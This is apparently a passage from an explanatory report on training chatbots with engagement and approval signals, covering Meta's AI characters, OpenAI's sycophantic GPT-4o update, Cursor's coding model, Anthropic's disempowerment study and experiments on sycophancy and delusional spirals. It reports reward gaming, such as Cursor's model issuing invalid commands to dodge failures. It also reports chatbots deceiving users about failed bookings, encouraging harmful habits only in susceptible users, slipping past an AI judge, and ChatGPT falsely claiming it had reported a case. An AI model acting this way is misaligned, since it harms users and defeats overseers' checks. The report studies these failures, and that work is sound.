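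Engagement is measured across users over a week and can't be calculated from a single reply, so the team trained reward models as proxies for it. They trained the main one on the choices of paid annotators, who read conversations or chatted with the characters themselves, and picked the more engaging of two replies. Smaller models predicted user reactions, such as a thumbs-up or another message. After each release, the team collected new conversations, updated the reward models, trained the next version and tested it on live users.

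Seven of the eight versions released after launch improved engagement. Version 11 raised breadth by 4.5 per cent and depth by 18.2 per cent, and version 14 raised them by 8.8 and 11.2 per cent. The largest gain in depth for any version was 19.4 per cent. These are large gains for a mature product, but not all of them came from better conversation. Version 9 could draw pictures on request, which raised breadth by 1.7 per cent. Version 10 also sent pictures unasked when the model predicted that one would make the chat livelier, and breadth rose another 2.1 per cent, partly for other reasons.

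The tuning made the model worse at tasks outside the product's main purpose. By version 7, it scored 50.5 per cent on a set of hard mathematics problems, against 68.0 for the model it started from, and 66.6 per cent on basic programming problems, against 86.0. Few people ask a fictional character to write code, so Meta could reasonably accept this. The model also became much better at staying in character, which people who design their own characters presumably wanted. It broke its character instructions in 26.6 per cent of test replies at version 2 and 5.8 per cent at version 8.

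Version 12 was the failure. In the live test, breadth rose by only 0.05 per cent and depth fell by 2.9 per cent. Before each release, Nie and colleagues calculated a win rate, the share of prompts on which a reward model preferred the new version's reply to the old one's. A rate of 50 per cent means no change, and successful versions usually scored between 50 and 65. Version 12 scored 70.7 per cent on conversations from the public but 43.7 per cent on conversations from internal testers, so by the second measure it was worse than its predecessor.

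The team concluded that training had pushed the model towards responses that the reward model could not score reliably, the extremal Goodhart problem described in the previous section. The reward model was a rough guide to begin with. By the end of 2024, the latest one agreed with annotators on 65 per cent of their choices in live chats, where guessing would give 50. Nie and colleagues now keep win rates below 65 per cent, aim for 60, and treat a wide gap between the two win rates as a warning. Versions 13 to 15 followed this rule, and engagement rose again.

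The rule is sensible, but it rests on a single clear failure. The team also changed its annotation guidelines and data mix after version 12, partly to reduce a surge in emojis, so the recovery can't be credited to the ceiling alone. A more important limit is that the team noticed the failure because engagement fell. If version 12 had kept people chatting longer by making them feel guilty about leaving, it would have looked like a success on engagement.

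The user reactions themselves had only a small part in this training. In a small study, predictions of a thumbs-up and of another message agreed closely with the annotators' preferences, so they did carry information. Nie and colleagues still judged them unsuitable as a direct reward for reinforcement learning, because four biases made them easy to exploit:

- **Delayed feedback.** Users often ignore a clarifying question and then give a thumbs-up to the concrete answer that follows it. A reward model trained on those clicks prefers long answers to useful questions.
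- **Endings.** Users tend to click as a conversation closes, amid thanks, good-nights and flattery. The team linked this to the sycophancy that OpenAI had found in ChatGPT.
- **Topic.** The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs a lot between, for example, romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model can predict clicks fairly well by recognising the topic, without judging the reply at all.
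- **Earlier mood.** The reward models relied too much on how satisfied the user had seemed in previous turns, for which the latest reply deserves neither credit nor blame.

The bias towards endings also produced the farewells in Meta AI, so two teams found it in separate products. Nie and colleagues settled on using the predicted reactions to help choose which candidate replies to train on. This still trains the model on what users click, but with less optimisation pressure than a direct reward.

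The team listed wellbeing, along with entertainment and social connection, among the things the product is meant to support, but they tracked the character of the replies. Between the first version and the last, the share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45 to 60 per cent, and the share with a preachy tone fell from about 25 per cent to under 18. In conversations with the public, refusals of harmless requests dropped from over 20 per cent to under 5. Fewer such refusals are very likely good for users. The fall in preachiness is harder to judge, because an automated grader could count advice to sleep on a decision as preaching.

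Nie and colleagues report nothing about users' mood, loneliness or sleep, or about whether users were glad to have spent the extra time.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, is the best-known case because the public noticed it within hours. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user from earlier conversations) and an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

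Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reconstructed the internal testing in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers produced many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety. One of these, known internally as HH, stood out in A/B tests. According to four employees, users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. Return rates had by then become an important measure for the ChatGPT team. The article gives no figures for either effect.

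OpenAI also asks experienced staff to talk to each new model, which it calls a "vibe check". The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was off because it did too much to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Published accounts seem to conflict on how clear this warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the Times that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

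The company's release process included no test for sycophancy, although the company was researching related problems. It therefore had only the unease of some experts to weigh against good scores and happy test users. It went ahead with the release and later called this "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was flattering them absurdly. One asked, as a joke, whether a café serving soggy cereal was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it "has potential". By Sunday OpenAI had accepted that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

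OpenAI's explanation of the cause became more detailed and more cautious over the following days. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. On 2 May, it wrote that its "early assessment" was that the changes "may have played a part" in combination. OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable replies and had "likely" amplified the shift. Memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

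Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a blunter explanation, which is that the teams that examined HH found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. The two explanations are compatible, but neither includes a comparison with the same update trained without the thumbs signal, which would settle the matter. Training on that signal probably contributed to the sycophancy, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how much. The experiment by Han and colleagues is cleaner evidence that an approval signal can crowd out other goals, because their versions differed only in the weight given to hearts.

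HH also failed differently from Meta's heart-trained assistant. OpenAI's testers complained that the chatbot wouldn't let the conversation end, and according to the employees, users both liked it more and returned more often. Enthusiasm and engagement may have risen together because OpenAI combined its click data with other signals and made other changes, but the company has published too little about the training to say.

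Oddly, the test users liked a model that the public attacked within days. Perhaps people enjoy flattery at first but find it irritating after many replies, and the A/B tests mostly captured the early ones. OpenAI's remark about interactions changing over time fits this explanation, and if it is right, a longer test might have caught the problem. Or perhaps most people went on liking HH, and the complaints came from a minority who post about AI. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that the users who hated it were the most vocal. In that case no test of approval, however long, would have stopped the release, and the objection to HH has to rest on what flattery does to people who enjoy it.

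The rollback did not remove all the sycophancy. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known as GG, because an older one would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had complained that the last couple of updates, which included GG, were too sycophantic. GG again became the default for hundreds of millions of people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. The withdrawn version, HH, was the default for only a few days, so it can account for few of them at most. A list of cases also can't show how many of these people would have become ill anyway.

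OpenAI promised to treat personality and behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release even when A/B tests look good, and to give long-term satisfaction more weight. It still had a commercial interest in return visits. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the newer, safer model was not connecting with users. The accompanying memo set a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year. A spokeswoman defended the attention to return visits, saying they show ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. That is often true, and return visits are probably a good measure of usefulness for someone who uses ChatGPT to fix spreadsheets.

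### What other companies have disclosed

*Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, reports that Musk championed a metric called "user active seconds" at xAI. The article covers what managers tracked and how they instructed the chatbot, but not training on user reactions.

MiniMax's *Worlds to Dream, Stories to Live* describes how the company, which makes the role-play apps Talkie and Xingye, stopped relying on engagement tests. Until mid-2024, it judged new models largely by how long people kept using the app, how much time they spent in it and how many turns their conversations lasted. It changed for practical reasons. A test could take a week or more, and long-term users had such settled habits with their characters that even a better model felt wrong to them. Some complained on social media or manually switched back to the old version. If MiniMax is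 right, engagement figures can also make an improvement look like a failure.

MiniMax's replacement is an automated test in which models hold 100-turn conversations and a grader looks for specific errors, such as a character contradicting the story or confusing who is who. Although MiniMax no longer relies on users to show that they want to keep talking, the test also counts it as an error if a reply gives them no opening to continue. A farewell like those that drew heart reactions from Meta's users would probably lose points.

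User reactions have worked better as a reward where users have a concrete task to finish. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor, a programming software company, trains its coding model on live users' responses and releases a new version as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.3 per cent, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.1 per cent.

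Cursor's model also learned to game its reward. The engineers at first discarded training examples in which the model issued an invalid command. The model then began issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a bad score until the engineers counted those examples as failures. Later, it put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward could not penalise unwritten code. The rate of edits started to drop, and the engineers changed the reward again.

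Meta's model asked half as many follow-up questions, because users tend to give hearts at the end of conversations. Cursor's model began asking too many clarifying questions, because asking one was safer than writing code. In both cases, the number of questions depended on a quirk of the reward and had little to do with whether a question was needed.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live users make this kind of cheating easier to catch. A model that exploits a simulated test gets a higher score, but people trying to get work done will object, so each attempted hack amounts to a bug report. They have a point, since the complaints about GPT-4o reached OpenAI within two days, but this only works if users notice the fault. A programmer finds out fairly quickly that code doesn't run, while the woman with the business plan may need a year to find out that the praise was empty, and by then she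 is unlikely to change her thumbs-up.

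## Whose approval rises when an answer may harm them

Anthropic has some data on whether the conversations Claude's users like best are also the most likely to harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated system to look for risks in 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025, then compared the risks it found with users' ratings in a separate sample.

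### Risky conversations with Claude and how users rated them

The researchers looked for disempowerment. They say an interaction disempowers someone if it makes their beliefs less accurate, shifts their value judgments away from what they really value, or leads them to act against their own values. The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what a person valued or did next, so they mostly measured disempowerment *potential*, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could have one of these effects. They compare this to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's prescriptions and much of what the patient understands about the illness, so there is potential for harm even if the doctor is conscientious.

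Claude Opus 4.5 graded each conversation from "none" to "severe" on three scales. The approximate rates below are from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Kind of potential | What happens in the conversation | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms doubtful or false beliefs, or makes things up | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | The user leaves moral judgments to Claude | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
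| Action distortion | The user leaves personal decisions or messages to Claude | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Confirming a user's belief in a government plot counts as severe reality distortion potential. Conversations with severe potential of this kind are rare, at about 0.076 per cent, but a service handling 100 million conversations daily would have about 76,000 of them each day. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, against less than 1 per cent of those on software. For business and finance, which would include the woman's conversation about her plan, the figure was about 1.2 per cent.

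These figures are rough. More than 95 per cent of the automated grades were within one level of a human's grade, but on a four-level scale even random grades would fall that close at least half the time. Reality distortion potential requires that Claude got something wrong or left an error unchallenged. The other two scales mostly record that the user handed something over to Claude, so a man who regularly has Claude word his messages to his sister could score on action distortion even if every message expressed exactly what he meant.

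Sharma and colleagues graded more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than rated conversations overall. The pattern held across subject areas, so it doesn't arise merely because people rate relationship advice more generously than computer code.

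The higher ratings could still have other causes. Few users rate anything, and those who do may be unusual. A rating covers the whole conversation, which might run to a hundred messages, so a user may have been responding to a harmless part of it. Most importantly, nobody knows how the same users would have rated a reply that challenged them. People who have long personal conversations with a chatbot may be fonder of it, and might have given a sound reply a thumbs-up too. The researchers conclude only that if users had noticed these features and disliked them, the ratings should have been lower, and they weren't. A company monitoring its thumbs data would therefore have had no warning of the problem.

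Sharma and colleagues also suggest that the ratings could reflect a robust human desire to defer. Someone going through a divorce may be relieved to have a chatbot word a letter, and may be just as glad of it a year later. In that case the high rating is correct, and a chatbot that kept telling them to consult their own values would be a nuisance. This explanation is quite plausible for decisions and messages but less so for false beliefs, since few people who ask whether their colleagues are spying on them want a wrong answer.

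The pattern appears to reverse once users have acted. The share of thumbs-up was well below the baseline in conversations with signs that the user had taken an action or adopted a value judgment that wasn't truly their own. Some of these users had sent messages drafted by Claude to partners or relatives, then came back and wrote things like "I should have listened to my own intuition".

Much of this reversal arises because the researchers identified cases partly by expressions of regret, and people who have just expressed regret will naturally give poor ratings. False beliefs are a better test because the researchers looked for signs that a user had adopted the belief or acted on it, for example by confronting a supposed conspirator, and did not require regret. Those users still gave more thumbs-up than the baseline. Ratings may therefore fall when people realise that a chatbot has misled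 them, but there is little evidence that they usually realise it.

### What reward models made of the same preference

Companies seldom train on raw clicks alone, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model (also called a reward model) that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations that ended by inviting a disempowering reply, for instance by asking Claude to confirm a claim or make a decision. The researchers kept the 360 most likely to produce such a reply. They then used the preference model for best-of-$n$ sampling from Claude Sonnet 4.5, with $n$ up to 32.

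The share of disempowering replies barely changed as $n$ grew. This preference model evidently did not favour such replies, although the thumbs data suggests that users do. That is good news for companies that use such models instead of raw clicks. But the model did not penalise these replies either, so a chatbot that often gave them at the start would continue to do so. The result is imprecise, because the automated grader sometimes graded two replies with identical advice differently if one added a phrase like "but you know best".

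Raters had already favoured agreement in older preference data. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023) analysed 15,000 pairs of answers that paid raters had compared for Anthropic. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and friendliness, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature helped an answer to win. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of winning, though truthfulness helped as well. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, so the bias was modest in any one comparison, but a reward model learns from thousands of them.

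The same team wrote answers to 266 common misconceptions. Claude 2's preference model rated a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. It usually rated a correction with an explanation above the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it rated the agreeing answer higher 45 per cent of the time. Crowd workers also tended to prefer the explained correction, though less reliably for harder misconceptions. They were judging replies to somebody else's mistake, and a user who held the belief would probably have been less likely to prefer the correction.

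### Experiments with people in a quarrel

Experiments can supply the missing comparison because researchers can randomly assign people to different replies. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

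The researchers first tested how chatbots respond to quarrels, using 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only posts where readers had decided against the writer. Eleven AI models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, sided with the writer in 51 per cent of these cases on average.

In two of the experiments, a total of 1,605 participants imagined themselves as the writer of one of four such posts. They read a reply that either approved of the writer's behaviour or agreed with the Reddit verdict. In the third experiment, 800 participants recalled a real quarrel of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Everyone then answered questions on seven-point scales. The table gives the estimated effect, in points, of getting approval rather than disapproval.

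| Outcome | Imagined quarrel, first experiment | Imagined quarrel, second experiment | Own quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants also trusted the adviser more when it approved. When they wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75 per cent of those whose adviser had disapproved apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those whose adviser had approved. Whether the tone was friendly or neutral made no significant difference to how participants judged the quarrel, and neither did telling them that the reply came from a human. Participants often described the approving chatbot as fair or objective.

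These are clear effects from short interactions, and approval and possible harm increased together. The amount of harm is less certain, especially in the third experiment. In the preprint that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) released under the same title, the chatbot's hidden instructions were to treat the participant's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite of all three. Nobody had judged who was at fault in these quarrels. Some participants may have had nothing to apologise for, in which case the approving chatbot was right and the disapproving one pushed them towards a needless apology. The imagined quarrels are better evidence of harm because the Reddit verdict provides a standard for judging fault, though it reflects only one online community.

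The experiments also had no neutral condition because, Cheng and colleagues explain, participants often took neutral replies as approval. Part of each gap may therefore reflect the effect of condemnation rather than approval. A good friend would probably respond differently, perhaps by sympathising and then asking how the other person saw it, and the experiments don't show how people would rate that. The results suggest that users tolerate criticism. In the third experiment, the chatbot's approval raised its quality rating by about 9 per cent, which puts the average for the disapproving chatbot at roughly 5 out of 7. A company might lose only a little user approval if its chatbot offered an honest second opinion.

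The participants answered straight after the conversation, so the study can't show whether anyone later apologised or changed their mind about the chatbot. The results do indicate that the effect isn't limited to a few vulnerable people, because it remained after the researchers accounted for age, gender, personality and experience with AI. They concluded that almost anyone can be susceptible. In this report, a susceptible user is one who can be led to approve of an answer that harms them. This may vary during the day, so the woman with the business plan might be more susceptible at one in the morning than at lunchtime.

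### Training a chatbot on simulated users

A chatbot learns to give a harmful reply that people like only if it produces that reply during training and the training reinforces it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether this would happen, using language models to play the users.

They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and repeated the following steps:

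1. The chatbot replied to users in a large number of invented situations.
2. Another language model took the user's point of view and rated each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers labelled the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, and discarded the rest.
4. They trained the chatbot to make replies like the thumbs-up ones more likely and replies like the thumbs-down ones less likely, then went back to the first step.

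The researchers trained with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, which uses single replies marked good or bad, and stopped when the ratings levelled off. In each of their four settings, a harmful reply could get a better rating than a sound one.

| Setting | The user's situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants support for a harmful habit, such as gambling | Encourage the habit and leave out its consequences |
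| Booking help | Wants a ticket, but the booking system fails out of sight | Claim that the booking worked, or cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice on an action | Is unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking | Play down the risks so that the user goes ahead |
| Political questions | Asks a question that reveals an opinion | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, although the original chatbot almost never showed it except in some of the advice conversations. A few replies that leaned slightly towards what the user wanted were enough to start it, because they got better ratings and the next round built on them. The researchers saw the same thing with three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

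At this stage every simulated user rewarded harmful replies, which is unrealistic, particularly for therapy. Many real people would give a low rating to a therapist who told them to keep gambling. Williams and colleagues therefore mixed susceptible users with others in the therapy setting. The chatbot received a short profile of each user, which described susceptible users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and made the others seem independent. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful habits in that group and to give everyone else appropriate advice.

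### Why 2 per cent can be enough

A small example with invented numbers shows why training can favour this behaviour. Suppose a chatbot can answer in a sound style or a harmful one. Among susceptible users, 90 per cent approve of the harmful style and 30 per cent of the sound one. Among everyone else, 20 per cent approve of the harmful style and 50 per cent of the sound one. If 2 per cent of users are susceptible, giving everyone sound answers earns an average approval of

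$$0.02 \times 0.3 + 0.98 \times 0.5 = 0.496$$

The other two options follow in the same way.

| Who gets harmful answers | Approval among susceptible users | Approval among others | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 30% | 50% | 0.496 |
| Everybody | 90% | 20% | 0.214 |
| Susceptible users only | 90% | 50% | 0.508 |

A chatbot that can't tell which users are susceptible gets far higher average approval by giving everyone sound answers, and this would hold until a third of its users were susceptible. Once it can tell, it gets the highest average approval by giving harmful answers only to the 2 per cent who are susceptible.

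In an A/B test, the harmful version would look like a small improvement. Breaking the results down by group wouldn't reveal the harm either, because the harmed users would be the most satisfied group, with approval up from 30 to 90 per cent. Most people would get sound answers and have nothing to complain about, whereas OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update flattered people so widely that they noticed within hours. If 2 per cent of users were harmed on a service with 500 million weekly users, that would be 10 million people.

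The weak point of this strategy is that the chatbot has to recognise susceptible users fairly accurately. Let $p$ be the probability that a particular user is susceptible, given everything the chatbot has to go on. The harmful style earns more approval from that user only if

$$0.9p + 0.2(1-p) > 0.3p + 0.5(1-p)$$

which means that $p$ must be above one third. To get there from 2 per cent, the chatbot needs a cue that is about 25 times as common among susceptible users as among others. A profile that calls someone gullible might be that informative, but a sad tone probably isn't, because plenty of sensible people are sad.

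Williams and colleagues ran further tests in which half the users were susceptible but their profiles no longer called them gullible. In one version, the only sign of susceptibility was that these users liked red while the others liked blue, and the chatbot learned to use this cue even faster than it had learned to use gullibility. In another, both groups began with identical messages, so the chatbot had to tell them apart during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with susceptible users and 20 per cent with the others.

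If susceptible users were rare, that last success rate would produce lower average approval than giving everyone sound answers. With the approval figures from the example, the average would be 0.595 when half the users are susceptible, compared with 0.4 for sound answers. When 2 per cent are susceptible, it would be 0.446, compared with 0.496 for sound answers. Further training would then probably make the chatbot more cautious, and the researchers also thought the error rates would change with the mix of users. Their result for 2 per cent is therefore strong evidence about chatbots that have an informative profile of the user, and weaker evidence about chatbots that have to guess from a few messages. Memory features bring real products closer to having such a profile.

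### Safety data and AI judges

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent harmful behaviour by mixing examples from public safety datasets into every round of training, where they made up as much as three quarters of the data. The chatbot still learned to encourage harmful habits, probably because ordinary safety examples contain nothing like the profile of a susceptible user. They therefore mainly teach the chatbot to behave well in situations where it already did.

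The added data improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, which made a harmful model look safer. These tests were already poor at detecting the problem. Even chatbots trained only on susceptible users often scored about the same as the original chatbot, and when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, any difference disappeared.

The other remedy was to have an AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations before each round of training and remove those it considered harmful. The researchers tried a plain instruction, a written set of principles and a five-point scale of harm, and in one version they used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harmful behaviour, but no version was best in every setting, and the judge failed in two of them, in different ways.

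In the therapy setting, the filter caught most of the openly harmful conversations. But the chatbot still learned from the borderline ones that got through, because susceptible users gave their best ratings to the permitted replies closest to the limit. The chatbot then went well past that limit in its own replies.

In the booking setting, the judge stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had worked, so the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. Users rated this well, and the judge mostly let it through, even though the researchers had told it that users couldn't see the error and that hiding an error counted as deception. A traveller with a false confirmation finds out at the airport, but one who was talked out of the trip may never learn that the booking system was down.

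GPT-4o-mini, the judge, was a small model even in 2024, and a stronger one would probably catch more of this. Some of the problem would remain, because training reinforces whatever pleases the user and passes the judge. The chatbot's written reasoning would not have been a dependable safeguard either. When the researchers asked a trained model to think on a scratchpad before it replied, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

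### How realistic the simulated users are

Susceptible users in this experiment approved of harmful answers because the researchers' prompts told the rating model to react that way. The experiment therefore can't show how many such people exist, only what training does if they exist, and Williams and colleagues base their argument on that. They concede that some details are artificial. The booking system always fails, and users who take the risky action always enjoy it at first. But they reply that a small minority of real users with similar reactions would be enough for their argument to hold.

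Such a minority plausibly exists. About 2 per cent of the conversations in the Claude study showed moderate or severe vulnerability, such as acute distress or a major upheaval in the user's life. That figure is a coincidence and does not confirm the minority's existence, because a vulnerable person may still recognise bad advice. The quarrel experiments suggest that in some situations a much larger share of people prefer a comfortable answer. If so, a chatbot would have less need to single out particular users, because it could learn which topics and moods make people in general easy to please.

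A bigger difference between the simulation and real products is the amount of feedback. Every simulated reply received a rating, whereas users of Meta's assistant put a heart on about one message in a thousand. If susceptible users click at that rate and make up 2 per cent of the traffic, a million replies yield about 20 hearts from them, including hearts for harmless replies about recipes. A company that trains on a million examples might never pick up such a weak pattern. One that handles a billion replies a day would collect about 20,000 of these hearts daily, which could well be enough to pick it up if the company used them all.

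Real companies also combine user reactions with other reward signals, which may limit this behaviour better than the safety data did here. But current chatbots are far more capable than Llama-3-8B and should be better at identifying what sort of person is using them.

Williams and colleagues did not test their method on real people, because it would have been expensive and, in a setting like therapy, hard to justify. A company that already trains on user reactions could look for the effect without putting anyone at risk by sending its chatbot the same message with different user profiles attached, before and after training, and comparing the advice. It would be hard to know which details to vary, since few testers would think to change something like a user's favourite colour.

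## How enthusiasm and intensity can reinforce each other

Williams and colleagues gave their simulated users fixed tastes, and the chatbot adapted to them. But a real conversation also changes the user. The woman with the business plan was probably calmer at 11 p.m. than at 1 a.m., and the chatbot's replies may be part of the reason. If her excitement makes the chatbot's replies more enthusiastic, and those replies excite her further, the two are in an escalation loop.

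Such a loop could run on three timescales. Within a conversation, each side matches and then heightens the other's tone. Across conversations, the chatbot's memory and the user's habits carry intensity from one day to the next. Across model versions, a company trains each new version on conversations with the users the last one attracted. Researchers have studied the loop within conversations most closely, and parts of the other two are still speculative.

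### When a loop grows and when it dies away

An invented example shows how much depends on small differences. Suppose the user answers each message with 0.9 times the model's intensity, and the model answers with 1.2 times the user's. Each round then multiplies intensity by

$$0.9 \times 1.2 = 1.08$$

Suppose the user returns 0.9 times the model's intensity in each round. If the model returns 1.2 times the user's intensity, the product is 1.08, and intensity grows about 47-fold over 50 rounds. If the model returns only 1.05 times the user's intensity, the product is 0.945, and about 6 per cent of the original intensity is left after 50 rounds. In both cases the user calms things down slightly at every turn. Intensity grows only if the model returns more than 1/0.9, or about 1.11, times the user's intensity, so a difference in tone too small to notice in a single reply can decide whether a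 long conversation heats up or cools down.

A loop below the tipping point can still amplify. If the user adds one unit of excitement each round, such as a new idea for the business, intensity settles at about 18 units when the product is 0.945, compared with 2 units when it is 0.5. Evidence that each side influences the other therefore doesn't show that intensity will grow without limit.

The example is linear, but real conversations are not. Nobody can become 47 times as excited, so growth must level off. With a ceiling at ten times the starting level, it would stop after about 30 rounds. People also get tired or bored. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) cites evidence that users soon tire of very similar content. Other people interrupt too, as when the woman's partner comes downstairs and asks why she is still up. These limits probably stop most exchanges long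 before they become dangerous. Rising intensity can also do good, as when an encouraging tutor and a keen student spur each other on.

### Evidence from inside conversations

The model's half of the loop is easier to test. Nie and colleagues did so while training Meta's AI characters, by removing every emoji from the text that the reward model scored so that it couldn't reward emojis directly. Over 120 training steps, the average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48. The team concluded that the chatbot was imitating earlier turns in the training conversations and that training amplified the habit. They began cleaning those conversations, and a filter for overused phrases such as "OMG" and "mind blown" helped cut repetitive phrases by 60 per cent in live traffic.

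However, the emoji count rose during training, not within a single conversation, and nobody measured how users felt. The reward model may also have favoured lively wording that tends to come with emojis. A second training run with emojis also removed from the earlier turns would have helped to separate the two explanations, but the team doesn't report one.

The most detailed material on the user's half comes from people who were harmed. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyses Allan Brooks's ChatGPT transcripts, which run to more than a million words. For nearly a month in 2025, the chatbot encouraged Brooks to believe that the fate of the world was in his hands. It told him he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet, urged him to warn the US National Security Agency, and encouraged him to build a tractor beam and a personal energy shield.

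When Brooks realised what had happened, he asked ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI, and it replied that it was doing so. When he questioned this, it claimed to have raised an alert manually. A few hours later it told him that the case was marked for human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler, who used to work on safety there, that ChatGPT can't do any of this. When Brooks wrote to the company's support team, one of its replies encouraged him to give bad answers a thumbs-down, although he had taken most of a month to notice that the answers were bad.

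A single transcript can't show what Brooks would have believed if the replies had been different. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) looks for patterns across 19 people who reported psychological harm, many of them from a support group. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the model is known, it is mostly GPT-4o. The researchers used a language model to check each message for 28 features, such as a declaration of love or a claim that the chatbot is sentient.

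After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express romantic interest itself within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. After a romantic message from either side, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. These results fit an escalation loop, but someone who has fallen in love with a chatbot would also talk to it for longer whatever it replied. Moore and colleagues note that the romantic talk could be a cause or a result of heavy use. They also left out logs without signs of delusion, so the figures describe how harmful conversations go but can't be used to estimate how often intense conversations turn harmful.

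### Which side keeps a delusion going

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, tried to separate the two directions of influence, using what appear to be largely the same logs. They labelled each message according to whether it endorsed a delusion, meaning that the writer seemed to believe something impossible or wildly implausible. About 15 per cent of users' messages and about 29 per cent of chatbots' messages endorsed one.

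In their statistical model, every delusional message gives a push to later messages from both sides, and the push fades with time. For a user's message,

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \alpha + \beta_{CH}\, z_{CH} + \beta_{HH}\, z_{HH}$$

Here $P$ is the probability that the message endorses a delusion, and $\alpha$ sets the starting level. The term $z_{CH}$ adds up what remains of the pushes from the chatbot's earlier messages, $z_{HH}$ does the same for the user's own, and each $\beta$ is the strength of the corresponding path. A matching equation covers the chatbot's messages. The half-life in the table is the number of turns after which half of a push has gone. The last column gives the average amount each path added to the left-hand side of the equation. Adding 0.38 makes the odds about 1.5 times as high, and adding 1.09 makes them about three times as high.

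| Path of influence | Strength | Half-life in turns | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User to their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

Users strongly affected the chatbot's next reply, but this effect faded almost at once. The chatbot's effect on users was weaker but lasted longer. The chatbot's own earlier messages contributed most. Once it had endorsed a delusion, it tended to keep doing so, much as ChatGPT repeatedly told Brooks that it had reported his case.

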